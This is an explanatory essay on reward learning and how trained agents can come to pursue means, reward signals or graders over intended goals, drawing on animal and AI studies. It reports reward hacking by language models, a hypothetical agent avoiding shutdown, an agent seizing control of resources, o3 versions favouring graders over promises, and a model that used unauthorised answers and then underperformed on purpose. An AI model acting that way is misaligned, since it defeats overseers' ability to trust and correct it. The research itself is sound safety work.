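Such rewards can also arise without a designer choosing them, because many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and care about her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes the taste will keep cooking vegetables when it could be looking for a healthier ice cream.

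The usual method of reward learning assumes that a person prefers the clip with more reward in it. But a person will probably prefer a clip of a robot walking towards treasure to one of it walking away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) uses a similar example to show how the method comes to reward approaching the treasure.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). This happens when people compare single moves from the same starting state, their choices take into account the value of where each move leads, and enough comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, complete conflation produces the worst behaviour whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns some mixture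 of reward and value from them.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained in 2018 on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It kept receiving reward at the top of the ladder, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

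One remedy is to model people's choices more accurately. Van Roy describes a method that learns two functions, one for the reward within a clip and one for the value of its final state, so that expectations about the future need not be counted as reward. He also suggests that an agent keep learning what people want while it acts, particularly when a mistake could do a lot of damage. This would also help when circumstances change, if people notice the change before the agent does much harm.

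Another remedy is to reward the *advantage* of an action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has a negative advantage because moving on is better. Rewarding exact advantages preserves the best behaviour. But Marklund and colleagues report that agents in an earlier study did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

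The same error could give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose people want a system to shut itself down, and their feedback also rewards the steps leading to shutdown. The system could then get more reward by repeating those steps than by finishing. The usual argument is that an agent would avoid shutdown because staying on is useful for many goals, but here it would do so because only a running system can repeat the rewarded steps. Marklund and colleagues present this case as a hypothetical and do not test it in an experiment.

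### Appetites that outlast their use

Evolved desires can also outlast the environment that made them useful. In 1983, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base, much like a female's wing covers. The males clung to the bottles, and one held on while ants were biting it.

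For most of the beetles' history, anything large, brown and bumpy was very likely a female, so a strong attraction to those features helped the beetles reproduce. The attraction stayed the same when people began dropping bottles by the road. As with P23's reward, it had been harmless, and even useful, while the link between those features and females held.

The parallel is not exact. Nobody can tell by watching a beetle whether it finds these features rewarding or responds to them without learning. Either way, the correction has to come from selection over generations, if males that ignore bottles leave more offspring. A designer can change a reward function in a minute, but only after noticing the problem.

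### Language models rewarded for each step

Developers who train language models to solve mathematical problems can reward the model only for a correct final answer, but this gives it little information about where it went wrong. They can instead use a *process reward model*, a second network that scores each step of the solution. A sound step is a means to a correct answer. However, the model can usually add another step before it gives its answer, so if the step scores are added together, it may earn more reward by writing steps the solution doesn't need.

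Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested what happens when a model learns from the sum of these scores. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps, then used it to train a seven-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five sets of competition problems had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

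The process reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned the solution than to steps that carried it out, where mistakes are easier to make. So the language model learned what Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving": it wrote plans and left the problem unsolved.

Their remedy is to reward a solution according to its lowest-scoring step. Suppose, for illustration, that each planning step scores 0.9. If the scores are summed, three planning steps earn 2.7 and ten earn 9, so the model gains by writing more of them. Taking the minimum gives 0.9 in both cases, which removes that incentive.

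The remedy worked for a time, as these average scores show:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Summed step scores, at update 80 | About 30 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

However, the last three figures come from the best version of each model saved during training. With step scores alone, the model's behaviour went wrong again at around update 270, when it began to reply with "Thank you" or with nothing. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because its score for each step did not depend on whether a solution followed. In the illustration, too, a model that never attempts the calculation still gets 0.9, while a faulty attempt gets −0.5. Using the minimum removes the benefit of padding, but the model can still score well by avoiding the difficult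 part.

Checking some of the final answers helped because it put the objective back into the reward, but it was not a complete safeguard. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the step scores in another run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

A more recent case looks even more like an agent drinking for its own sake. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques of other models' answers, with extra reward for making the same points as human critics. Late in training, the model wrote identical critiques over and over. Its reward for the critiques went up while its reward for reaching the right verdict went down. The researchers responded by having the scoring system check for repetition first. An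 earlier version of the reward, which counted how many of the human critics' points the model had covered, had led it to write far too many critiques.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that several studies found models adding many correct but unnecessary steps, or using extremely few, without getting more answers right. The sign of the reward may explain part of this. If each step is 90% likely to be correct and the reward is 0.9 per step, ten steps total 9, so the model gains by adding steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that uses the logarithm of the probability instead, which is about −0.105 per step. Ten steps then total −1.05, so the model gets a higher reward by writing fewer. The sign of the second number in a Hungry-Thirsty reward matters for the same reason.

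Some of these failures involve a flawed measure as well as confusing means with ends. A process reward model that gives a high score to "Thank you" has misjudged that step. A correct step that adds nothing does earn its score under the designers' rule, but rewarding it still produces padding. The paper *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already found models writing nonsense and unnecessary steps, and reduced the problem by limiting step rewards so that their total stayed bounded.

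### Drives that can be satisfied

If the problem is unlimited reward for a means, a designer could limit that reward. A homeostatic drive such as thirst has a limit built in, because drinking past the setpoint lowers the reward. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should have many goals of this kind. Its author traces the idea to a 2017 post. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes a target range for most goals that come from biology or emotion, and diminishing returns for most instrumental goals.

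*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) adds that an agent with bounded goals has less reason to do something extreme, because it can get only a little more reward. This argument works well against hoarding. An agent whose reward grows with every litre of water it owns always gains from another litre, while an agent with a setpoint of 10 litres stops gaining once it has 10.

Satiation works less well in the Hungry-Thirsty world, where thirst is already a need that the agent can satisfy. A second drink does nothing for an agent that is not thirsty, but thirst comes back, and the agent can earn the reward for relieving it each time. Satiation therefore limits how much the agent gains from water at one time, but not how much of its life it spends getting water.

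The simple homeostatic reward [−2, −1, −1, 0] subtracts one point each for hunger and thirst. In the changed world, where a thirsty agent can eat, staying at the food earns −1 per step and the old route earns −0.74. The agent therefore keeps leaving the food, even though both of its drives have setpoints. If hunger counts twice, the old route earns −1.21 and the agent stays. The outcome depends on the weights of the two drives, as it did for the rewards without a setpoint.

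A setpoint also protects nobody unless the agent learns to respect it. Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test this, with an open area of five by five cells. In one of them, the agent simply has to eat as much as it can. In another, eating still adds to its score, but the agent loses points for having too little or too much food in its body. Three standard learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. The table gives average scores in worlds whose layout varied:

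| World | Random actions | Best of the learning algorithms | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited eating | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target range | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each with a target range | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

The best algorithm was almost perfect at unlimited eating but no better than chance at keeping its food level in range. With a fixed layout, its score on the second task rose to −72.91, still far below that of the handwritten rules. The task was therefore possible, but these algorithms failed to learn it. This does not show that setpoints make agents dangerous, and other algorithms or more training might well succeed. Earlier experiments with homeostatic rewards found that some agents can learn to regulate several needs.

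In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran a similar test on two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They removed the grid, so the model only had to choose how much to consume on each of 100 steps. It received the current level, its target and its past rewards as text. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

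Both models mostly kept a single variable near its target. With two independent variables, they often started well and then let one rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above a target of 100. At that step, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost almost 110,000 for excess.

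The model's behaviour scored terribly on the rewards it could see, so the model was not exploiting a loophole. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the model copied the pattern of its own recent answers. They ran ten trials per model and published examples of the failures, but did not say how common each failure was. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones. Still, the trials show that an agent can stay close to its targets for dozens of steps and then ignore one of them.

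### Seeking control to stay at the setpoint

Even an agent that keeps its internal variables exactly at their targets may have a reason to seek control over its surroundings. Its drive may be zero today, but someone could cut off its water supply tomorrow. It can reduce that risk by storing water, guarding the supply or preventing people from interfering.

A calculation, again not from a published source, shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an agent is at its setpoint, and its water supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing permanently on each step. After a failure, its drive would be 10 on every step. If γ is 0.99, the discounted sum of its expected future drives is about 91. Building a wall around the supply would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 and the sum to about 10.

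The agent would avoid 81 points of drive by building the wall, so it should build even if the work leaves it three units short of water for 20 steps, which would add about 55 points. The agent had no unmet need at the start, so satiation did not remove its incentive to build.

The same figures also support the case for bounded goals. A second wall that reduced the risk tenfold again would save only about 9 more, so it would not be worth the same effort. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* makes this argument more generally in a reply to a comment about agents that build walls or create other agents to help them. Wall-building is only one of many instrumental objectives, each with diminishing returns, so putting excessive resources into it would be inefficient.

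How much protection this gives depends on which harms the agent takes into account. It stops building when another wall would do more harm than good, as measured by its own drives. If the wall cuts off somebody else's water, the agent counts that harm only if the designer has included it. The incentive to build also grows with the agent's foresight. With γ at 0.999, the expected sum before building the first wall is about 5,000 instead of 91, and the agent might accept a great deal of thirst to build even a second or third wall.

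## Finding out what the trained agent wants

The same reward for relief from thirst could produce an agent that wants to be free of thirst or one that merely repeats a route between food and water. Only the first has a reason to guard its water supply. Saying that an agent wants something can simply mean that it changes its behaviour to keep getting that thing when the usual way stops working, without implying that it has feelings.

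### Four agents that drink when thirsty

Imagine four agents that learned from the same reward in the same world, and that all go to the water whenever they are thirsty. One is after the water itself, one is after relief from thirst, one is after the reward signal, and one has only learned a sequence of moves. An observer can tell them apart only when something changes. The table shows what each would do if it had information about the change but had not yet received any reward under the new conditions:

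| What the agent is after | Water moves to another corner | Water stops relieving thirst | A new switch ends thirst without water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Goes to the new corner | Keeps drinking | Keeps drinking |
| Relief from thirst | Goes to the new corner | Stops drinking | Uses the switch |
| The reward signal | Goes to the new corner | Stops drinking | Uses the switch |
| Nothing beyond its route | Walks to the old corner | Keeps drinking | Keeps drinking |

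None of these changes shows whether the agent wants relief from thirst or the reward signal, because the two still come together. Telling them apart requires another test, such as a button that sends the reward signal but leaves the agent thirsty. Only an agent that wants the signal has a reason to keep pressing it. An agent could also drink only as a means to eating, in which case it would stop drinking once thirst no longer prevented it from eating.

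An agent's first response to a change is the most informative, because later behaviour also reflects new learning. The Q-learning agent in the Hungry-Thirsty world stores a value for each action in each cell and bodily condition. If the water moved, a thirsty agent would at first walk to the old corner, and would use a new switch only by chance. After enough random actions, it would find the water and, if its reward favoured relief from thirst, learn to use the switch. It would then seem to want relief, though its first response had looked like habit.

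Psychologists use tests of this kind on animals. In a devaluation test, they make an outcome less valuable, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill of one food. They then see whether the rat still works for that food before it has tasted it again. In a revaluation test, they make the outcome more valuable instead.

### Rats that needed salt for the first time

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, ran a revaluation test on 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of water in its mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever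 but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of a severe lack of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory rats almost never experience this state, because their food contains plenty of salt. The next day the levers appeared again, this time with no salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it and were sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

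The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made every lever attractive. When the rats later tasted the salt water, they mostly reacted as if they liked it, but the salt lever became no more attractive. Some days after their sodium had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution since the day of the test.

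Animals do not always pass such tests. In some earlier experiments, rats that had to perform an action to get salt did not do so during their first salt shortage until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their rats succeeded because they had a distinctive object to approach. They also concede that learning about the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a lever as attractive. A rat may seem to want salt in one test and not in another, so a designer who tests an artificial agent in only one way could easily misjudge what it wants.

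### Why a stored value is not enough

Suppose a rat stores a single value for the salt lever and updates it by simple reinforcement learning, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of −1 for each squirt of salt. After 50 pairings, the value is −0.995. This value doesn't change with the state of the rat's body, so the rat should turn away when the lever next appears.

If the lever kept appearing alone, its value would move a tenth of the way to zero each time, reaching −0.35 after ten appearances, but it would never become positive. If the rat received salt each time and salt were now worth +1, the value would become positive after seven pairings. The real rats approached the lever at once, without any salt.

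Including the body's condition in the agent's state does not solve the problem. The Hungry-Thirsty agent has separate values for when it is thirsty and when it is not, but it must learn both sets from experience. A rat with a table of such values would have no useful entries for a salt shortage it had never experienced.

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula that adds log κ to the stored value when the cue appears, where κ depends on the current state of the brain. If κ is 1, the logarithm is zero and a stored value of −1 does not change. If κ rises to 10, the adjusted value is −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, and the lever becomes attractive. However, a κ that applied to every cue would have made the other two levers more attractive as well. So κ must be specific to salt, which means that the rat must have stored what the lever predicts as well as how bad the salt was.

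### One value for each need

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, build that information into the learning method. They split the reward into parts, one for each need:

r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ might be the amount of salt received and r₂ the amount of sugar. The weights m₁ and m₂ say how much the animal needs each of them at present, and a weight is negative if more would be harmful. The animal learns a separate value for each part by the usual rule:

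Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + α [rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

When it has to act, it combines them using its current needs:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

In the example above, 50 pairings give the salt lever a salt value of 0.995, which records only that salt is coming. With a weight of −1, the lever is worth −0.995. If a salt shortage changes the weight to +1, the lever is worth 0.995 without further learning. The sugar lever's worth does not change because its salt value is zero. In simulations, this model reproduced the rats' sudden approach to the salt lever, while an agent with a single stored value kept avoiding it.

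Millidge and colleagues suggest making each weight proportional to the gap between the setpoint and the current level, as in theories of drive reduction. Taken literally, this would make a rat at its setpoint indifferent to salt, but the real rats avoided it. The weight would also have to reflect how far a squirt of very salty water would push the rat past its setpoint.

An animal could also pass the salt test by planning ahead with a model of what each lever leads to, or by storing how often each state tends to follow each other state and working out new values whenever its needs change. The second alternative is called the successor representation. Millidge and colleagues compared it with their own method, reward bases, in a room of 36 cells with three kinds of object. The two performed about equally well, but reward bases stored 108 numbers and the successor representation stored 1,296.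 However, the successor representation can handle any change of reward, while reward bases can handle only changes among the needs that the designer or evolution set in advance.

Evidence from the brain is limited so far. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey expecting either juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on both the type of reward and how much the monkey valued it. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of both reward types, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

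Reward bases would not fully suit the Hungry-Thirsty agent. They keep a single food value for each place, averaged over visits, so the food corner could look valuable to an agent that was too thirsty to eat there. Whether the agent left to drink would depend on the weight for thirst, which somebody would still have to choose. The agent can adapt immediately to a change in its body, but if the water moved, it would have to learn new water values, because the old ones would still be highest at the old corner.

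### Is reward the agent's goal?

The salt experiment shows that an animal can want something it has only ever found unpleasant, so past rewards do not reliably predict what a learner will want next. Researchers who try to predict the goals of advanced AI systems disagree about whether a system trained by reward will come to want reward itself.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained agent probably will not want reward, at least not as its main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led up to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot is recognising rubbish and moving its arm, so the processes that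 do this become stronger. If the robot later finds out about the button, it will have no particular motive to seize it, because it has never acted for the sake of button presses.

Training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this favours agents that aim at anything that always goes along with reward just as strongly as agents that aim at reward itself. For example, if the agent receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that seek red objects. He adds that an agent that already cares about clearing rubbish would have reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the agent cares about.

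Proofs that a learning algorithm finds the behaviour with the highest reward do not show what the trained agent wants either, because they assume that the agent tries everything. A person who never tries cocaine does not learn to want it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner grants that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and expects that intelligent agents may too, as a weaker, secondary motive. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay's claims to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the world. He also says he had not analysed training that starts from a language model.

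In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour reward-seeking. Suppose that on two tasks in every hundred, the reward goes to something other than proper completion. An agent that always does the task properly then earns 98 rewards, while one that works out what will earn reward gets 100. Training on many tasks could amplify this small difference.

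Lukas Finnveden thought such gaps would nearly always exist when human ratings provide the reward, because an AI can usually do slightly better by working out what the person will rate highly. Byrnes replied that a small advantage need not decide the outcome, since other features of the training method could favour the simpler policy. He added that the order of events matters, because completing the task and receiving reward go together in an agent's first few successes, so it may come to want either or both. If it comes to want only the task and can already steer its own learning, it may avoid the situations that would teach it to want reward. Richard Ngo agreed that incomplete exploration could leave agents with other goals, but thought Turner had overstated how many researchers were making the mistake he described.

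Much of this disagreement depends on how often reward and task differ during training, and on whether the agent can detect the difference. For a Hungry-Thirsty agent with the bare objective, reward and task are the same, and the agent has no concept of reward. For a language model that has read about how people train language models, the two could differ and the model could detect it.

### Reward signals as evidence

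Part of the confusion may come from the word "reward". In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that people expect reward to be both what an agent is trying to obtain and the signal it learns from, which has to be simple enough to be innate, like the relief of a drink. Standard reinforcement learning uses a single number for both.

De Font-Reaulx argues that if people's goal were the innate reward signal, science and love would only be ways of triggering it, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. If reward were instead achieving one's own ultimate goals, such as proving a theorem, it would be hard to explain how people acquire those goals, because learning a goal already seems to require something to aim at.

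His solution is to treat the signal as evidence. Light reaching the eye carries information about how far away an object is, but the resulting judgement is about the object, not the light. Similarly, relief after a drink is evidence that drinking was good, and the mind tries to estimate and obtain the good itself, which he calls basic value. If such an agent knew that a switch produced the feeling of relief without any benefit, it would discount the feeling, as people discount an optical illusion, and would not use the switch.

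De Font-Reaulx shows that the ordinary learning rule still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if it is systematically misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food. This makes it hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an agent treats reward as evidence of value, since such an agent can learn exactly as any other does. The difference appears only when the agent discovers that a signal is false. A designer cannot assume that an artificial agent will then discount the signal, because an agent with a standard algorithm has no estimate of basic value apart from the rewards it receives.

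### Wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals

Byrnes distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. Researchers also call specification gaming *outer misalignment*, because the reward function does not match the designer's objective. They call goal misgeneralization *inner misalignment*, because the agent's learned goals do not match the reward function.

For animals, evolution is the designer, fitness is the objective, and thirst is part of the reward function. If an animal's only pond contains a deadly parasite, drinking from it still relieves thirst. This is an outer failure, because the reward function encourages behaviour that lowers the animal's fitness. An animal that keeps going back to a dry pond when a stream nearby would relieve its thirst shows an inner failure, because the reward function is still sound but what the animal has learned to seek no longer matches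 it.

A mismatch between an agent's learned goals and its reward can also offset a mismatch between the reward and what it was meant to promote. A person who has learned that a pond contains a parasite may refuse to drink from it despite being very thirsty. This person's goals depart from the reward in a way that improves fitness. A designer who found that an agent had stopped following its reward would therefore still have to find out whether the change helped or harmed the designer's aims.

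Byrnes argues that the reward function gets too little attention. Long textbooks on reinforcement learning spend a few paragraphs on what it should be and the rest on how agents maximise it, and he sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience. In 2025 he called for a field of research on reward design. Researchers could begin by asking what in the human brain's reward system leads people, at least sometimes, to care about one another. He treats designing a reward and deciding what an agent should want as separate problems.

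### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

Turner argued that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that aims at it. Evolution, for example, selected animals for fitness but produced animals that want food, sex and company. Christiano considered the human case weak evidence about AI training, because much in the human brain besides the search for reward seems to shape what people want. Byrnes questioned the relevance of fitness, since the reward a person learns from during life concerns things like hunger and friendship.

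The argument is partly about which process in AI corresponds to evolution. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) describes two ways a capable agent with its own goals might arise. In the first, an outer process searches through possible algorithms, runs each for a while, scores it and adjusts it, as evolution did with brains. The agent ends up with whatever goals the search happened to produce, and by default nobody knows what they are. In the second, people write the learning algorithm themselves, and a separate part of the system steers it with rewards as it learns. Byrnes thinks the human brain fits both descriptions, because evolution produced the whole brain and older parts of it now steer the cortex.

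He expects steering to be at least as likely a route to advanced AI, partly because the search is so slow. Evolution takes decades to test a single human life, which he compares to machine learning with one adjustment per decade. If he is right, AI training is more like one person's lifetime than like evolution, and evolution corresponds to the designers who choose the reward.

The search by Singh and colleagues contains both levels. Evolution is a good comparison for how the search found the thirst penalty, but not for how an agent learned the way to the water. Training a language model with reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Like evolution, it changes the system from outside according to a score, but it does so after each batch of attempts, and each change builds on what the model has already learned.

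### From coins to graders

Inner misalignment had appeared in small experiments by 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from that year that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right through the level instead. As long as the coin lies at the right-hand end, both goals produce the same behaviour. Moving the coin reveals which one the agent learned, just as moving the water would reveal an agent that only repeats its route.

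For a language model, the equivalent question is whether it is trying to do what its developers intend or what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. These are the same whenever the grader is right. Telling the model that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend is a poor test, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise the test and respond as it thinks the testers want.

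Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model believed. They made two copies and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same choice and measured how much their behaviour differed. This method resembles the salt experiment, in which researchers changed the rat's sodium level and watched what it did before any new reward could teach it.

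They applied this to saved versions of o3, a reasoning model, from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed at improving its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
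|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In another set of 14 coding tests, the documents concerned style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied from test to test. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, its behaviour changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made it more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to documents.

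The researchers also tested versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had already trained to cheat on tests of the model's code. The average shift in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for these versions and 33 for the unmodified model.

These results support Christiano's side on one point, since the models' beliefs about the grader influenced their choices, and for o3 this influence grew with training. They do not show that the models were reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because a model that broke its promise still finished its task, and nobody offered it reward for doing nothing. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding being changed by further training. They tested versions of o3 without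 safety training, so the figures may not apply to released models.

There are signs of similar behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues report that early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. Anthropic documented another case in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

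A model's written reasoning is weak evidence by itself, because the model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, or mention the grader and then do something else. When Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking directly, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Changing a model's beliefs only partly avoids this problem. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a contrast between grader and user as a test, and one of them chose the user because it expected graders to reward that choice.

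The designer of the coin game can fix the problem by putting the coin in different places during training, so that running to the right no longer earns reward. Varying the environment may not work against a model that pursues the grader's approval. In every new training environment, such a model can work out what the grader wants and score as well as a model that does what its developers intend, so training has nothing to correct. Punishing it for a bad action may only teach it what the grader checks in that situation. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and others as preliminary support for this concern, because alignment training in that study carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.
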